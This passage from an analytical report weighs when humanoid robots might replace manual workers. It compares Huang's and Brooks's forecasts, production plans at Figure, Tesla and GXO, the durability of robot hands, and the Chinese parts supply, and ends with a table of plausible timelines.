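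Huang and Brooks probably disagree less than those dates suggest, because Huang gave no standard for success and Brooks gave a demanding one. Brooks's forecast depends on his argument about touch, while Huang's remark includes no assumption about hands. Both have a commercial interest, since Nvidia sells chips for training and running robots, and Brooks's warehouse robots compete with humanoids.

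Brooks's date for profitable use looks too late if it covers narrow factory jobs. Aitu's 18-month payback is only the company's estimate, but if it holds in even one factory, and a machine for separating fabric counts as a humanoid with minimal dexterity, his date is wrong. Brooks is more pessimistic about drop-in replacement, and calls it fantasy to expect this "any time within decades". Nothing in the 2026 deployments contradicts that view, although policies for robots with grippers have improved faster than one would expect from his essay.

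Figure's factory can build 12,000 robots a year, and the company aims to build 100,000 a year within four years. Both numbers are for production, not sales. The robots completed only 56% of Figure's trials in unfamiliar homes, so the company could have enough robots well before they are dependable.

Other forecasts assume redesigned work. Lou expects companies to spend 2026 to 2028 proving that robots can do individual processes, and to begin combining several tasks on a larger scale between 2028 and 2030. GXO and the robot maker Apptronik plan to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026)). GXO also plans to use Digit at two more sites from early 2027 (EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026)). GXO would gain a great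 deal if humanoids worked well, yet its plans are cautious, which makes them better evidence than a robot maker's own targets.

### Can AI speed up the hardware?

AI can speed up design by proposing hand layouts, testing them in simulation and writing control software. It helps less with measuring how long a real hand lasts. A 5,000-hour test takes about seven months of continuous running. A company can test 100 hands at once and find random faults quickly, but worn gear teeth and stretched tendons appear only after long use. Engineers can increase the load to speed up the wear, but they then have to show that the hand fails in the same way as it does in normal work.

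Suppose a new version of a hand takes two months to design, seven to test and three to prepare for production. If AI cut the design time to one week, the whole cycle would fall from twelve months to a little over ten. AI would save more time if it reduced the number of versions needed from five to two, and this may be its main benefit for hardware.

Manufacturing is also slow to expand. If Tesla was building 400 robots a week in August 2026, it must increase output 50-fold to reach its goal of 20,000 a week. If output doubled every three months, Tesla would reach that goal in about 17 months, in early 2028. Musk allows at least a year from October 2026, and possibly longer because parts of the design are still changing. Each Optimus robot has about 10,000 parts, and a shortage of any one can stop the line.

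Human-like hands add a lot to this task. Figure equates 100,000 robots with 3 million actuators, or 30 per robot. That is about enough for a humanoid's body without its fingers, so a pair of hands with 20 actuators each would more than double the number. Hands that wear out quickly would raise it further. If hands last a year, a million robots need 2 million replacement hands annually, as many as it takes to build a million new robots. If hands last only a month, they need 24 million.

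The supply of parts is growing quickly, at least in China. Shanghai's main AI fair had just over 80 robotics and related companies in 2025 and more than 200 in 2026, according to Gasgoo. UBTech plans to be able to make 10,000 robots a year by the end of 2026, about nine times the number of full-size humanoids it sold in 2025. The American company Figure makes almost the whole robot itself because it couldn't find a mature supply chain. Chinese makers may therefore be able to expand production of human-like hands sooner than American ones.

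Faster AI progress may speed up automation mainly by reducing the need for better hands. Better control policies let robots do more with a gripper, as Physical Intelligence's robots have shown. AI could also make it cheaper to redesign work by planning layouts, designing special tools and programming the robots that use them. BMW already uses a 3D simulation of a whole assembly hall to look for jobs to automate before it changes anything. Companies that redesign work would benefit from this progress sooner than those waiting for a robot that can do every job as it is now.

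### Ranges and conditions

The ranges below are rough judgements. They assume that AI keeps improving quickly and that no law or shortage stops companies from using the robots.

| Kind of automation | Plausible period | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Simple end effectors doing selected tasks in many factories and warehouses | 2027 to 2032 | Robots work whole shifts with few stops and pay for themselves in two or three years |
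| Tens of thousands of robots with human-like hands doing selected factory tasks | 2028 to 2033 | Hands last for thousands of hours, and makers settle their designs |
| Drop-in replacement in many factory and warehouse jobs | 2030 to 2040 | Policies handle unfamiliar tasks, and walking robots are safe beside people |
| Drop-in replacement in most manual jobs, including repair and home care | 2032 to after 2045 | All of the above, with cheap hands and touch good enough for work the robot can't see |

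Drop-in replacement of human workers can arrive on the earliest dates only if control policies and hands improve together. If policies improve quickly but hands keep wearing out, robots with simple end effectors will do more of the work, and people will keep the tasks that need dexterous fingers. If hands improve first, buyers will have little reason to pay extra for them until policies are good enough to use them.

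Tesla's first robot deliveries to outside customers, due around the end of 2027, will be an early test. If customers' robots run for a year without frequent hand replacements, the earlier half of each range for human-like hands becomes more likely. If Tesla delivers on time but customers use the robots only to move boxes, that will be stronger evidence of Tesla's ability to manufacture robots than of the value of five fingers.
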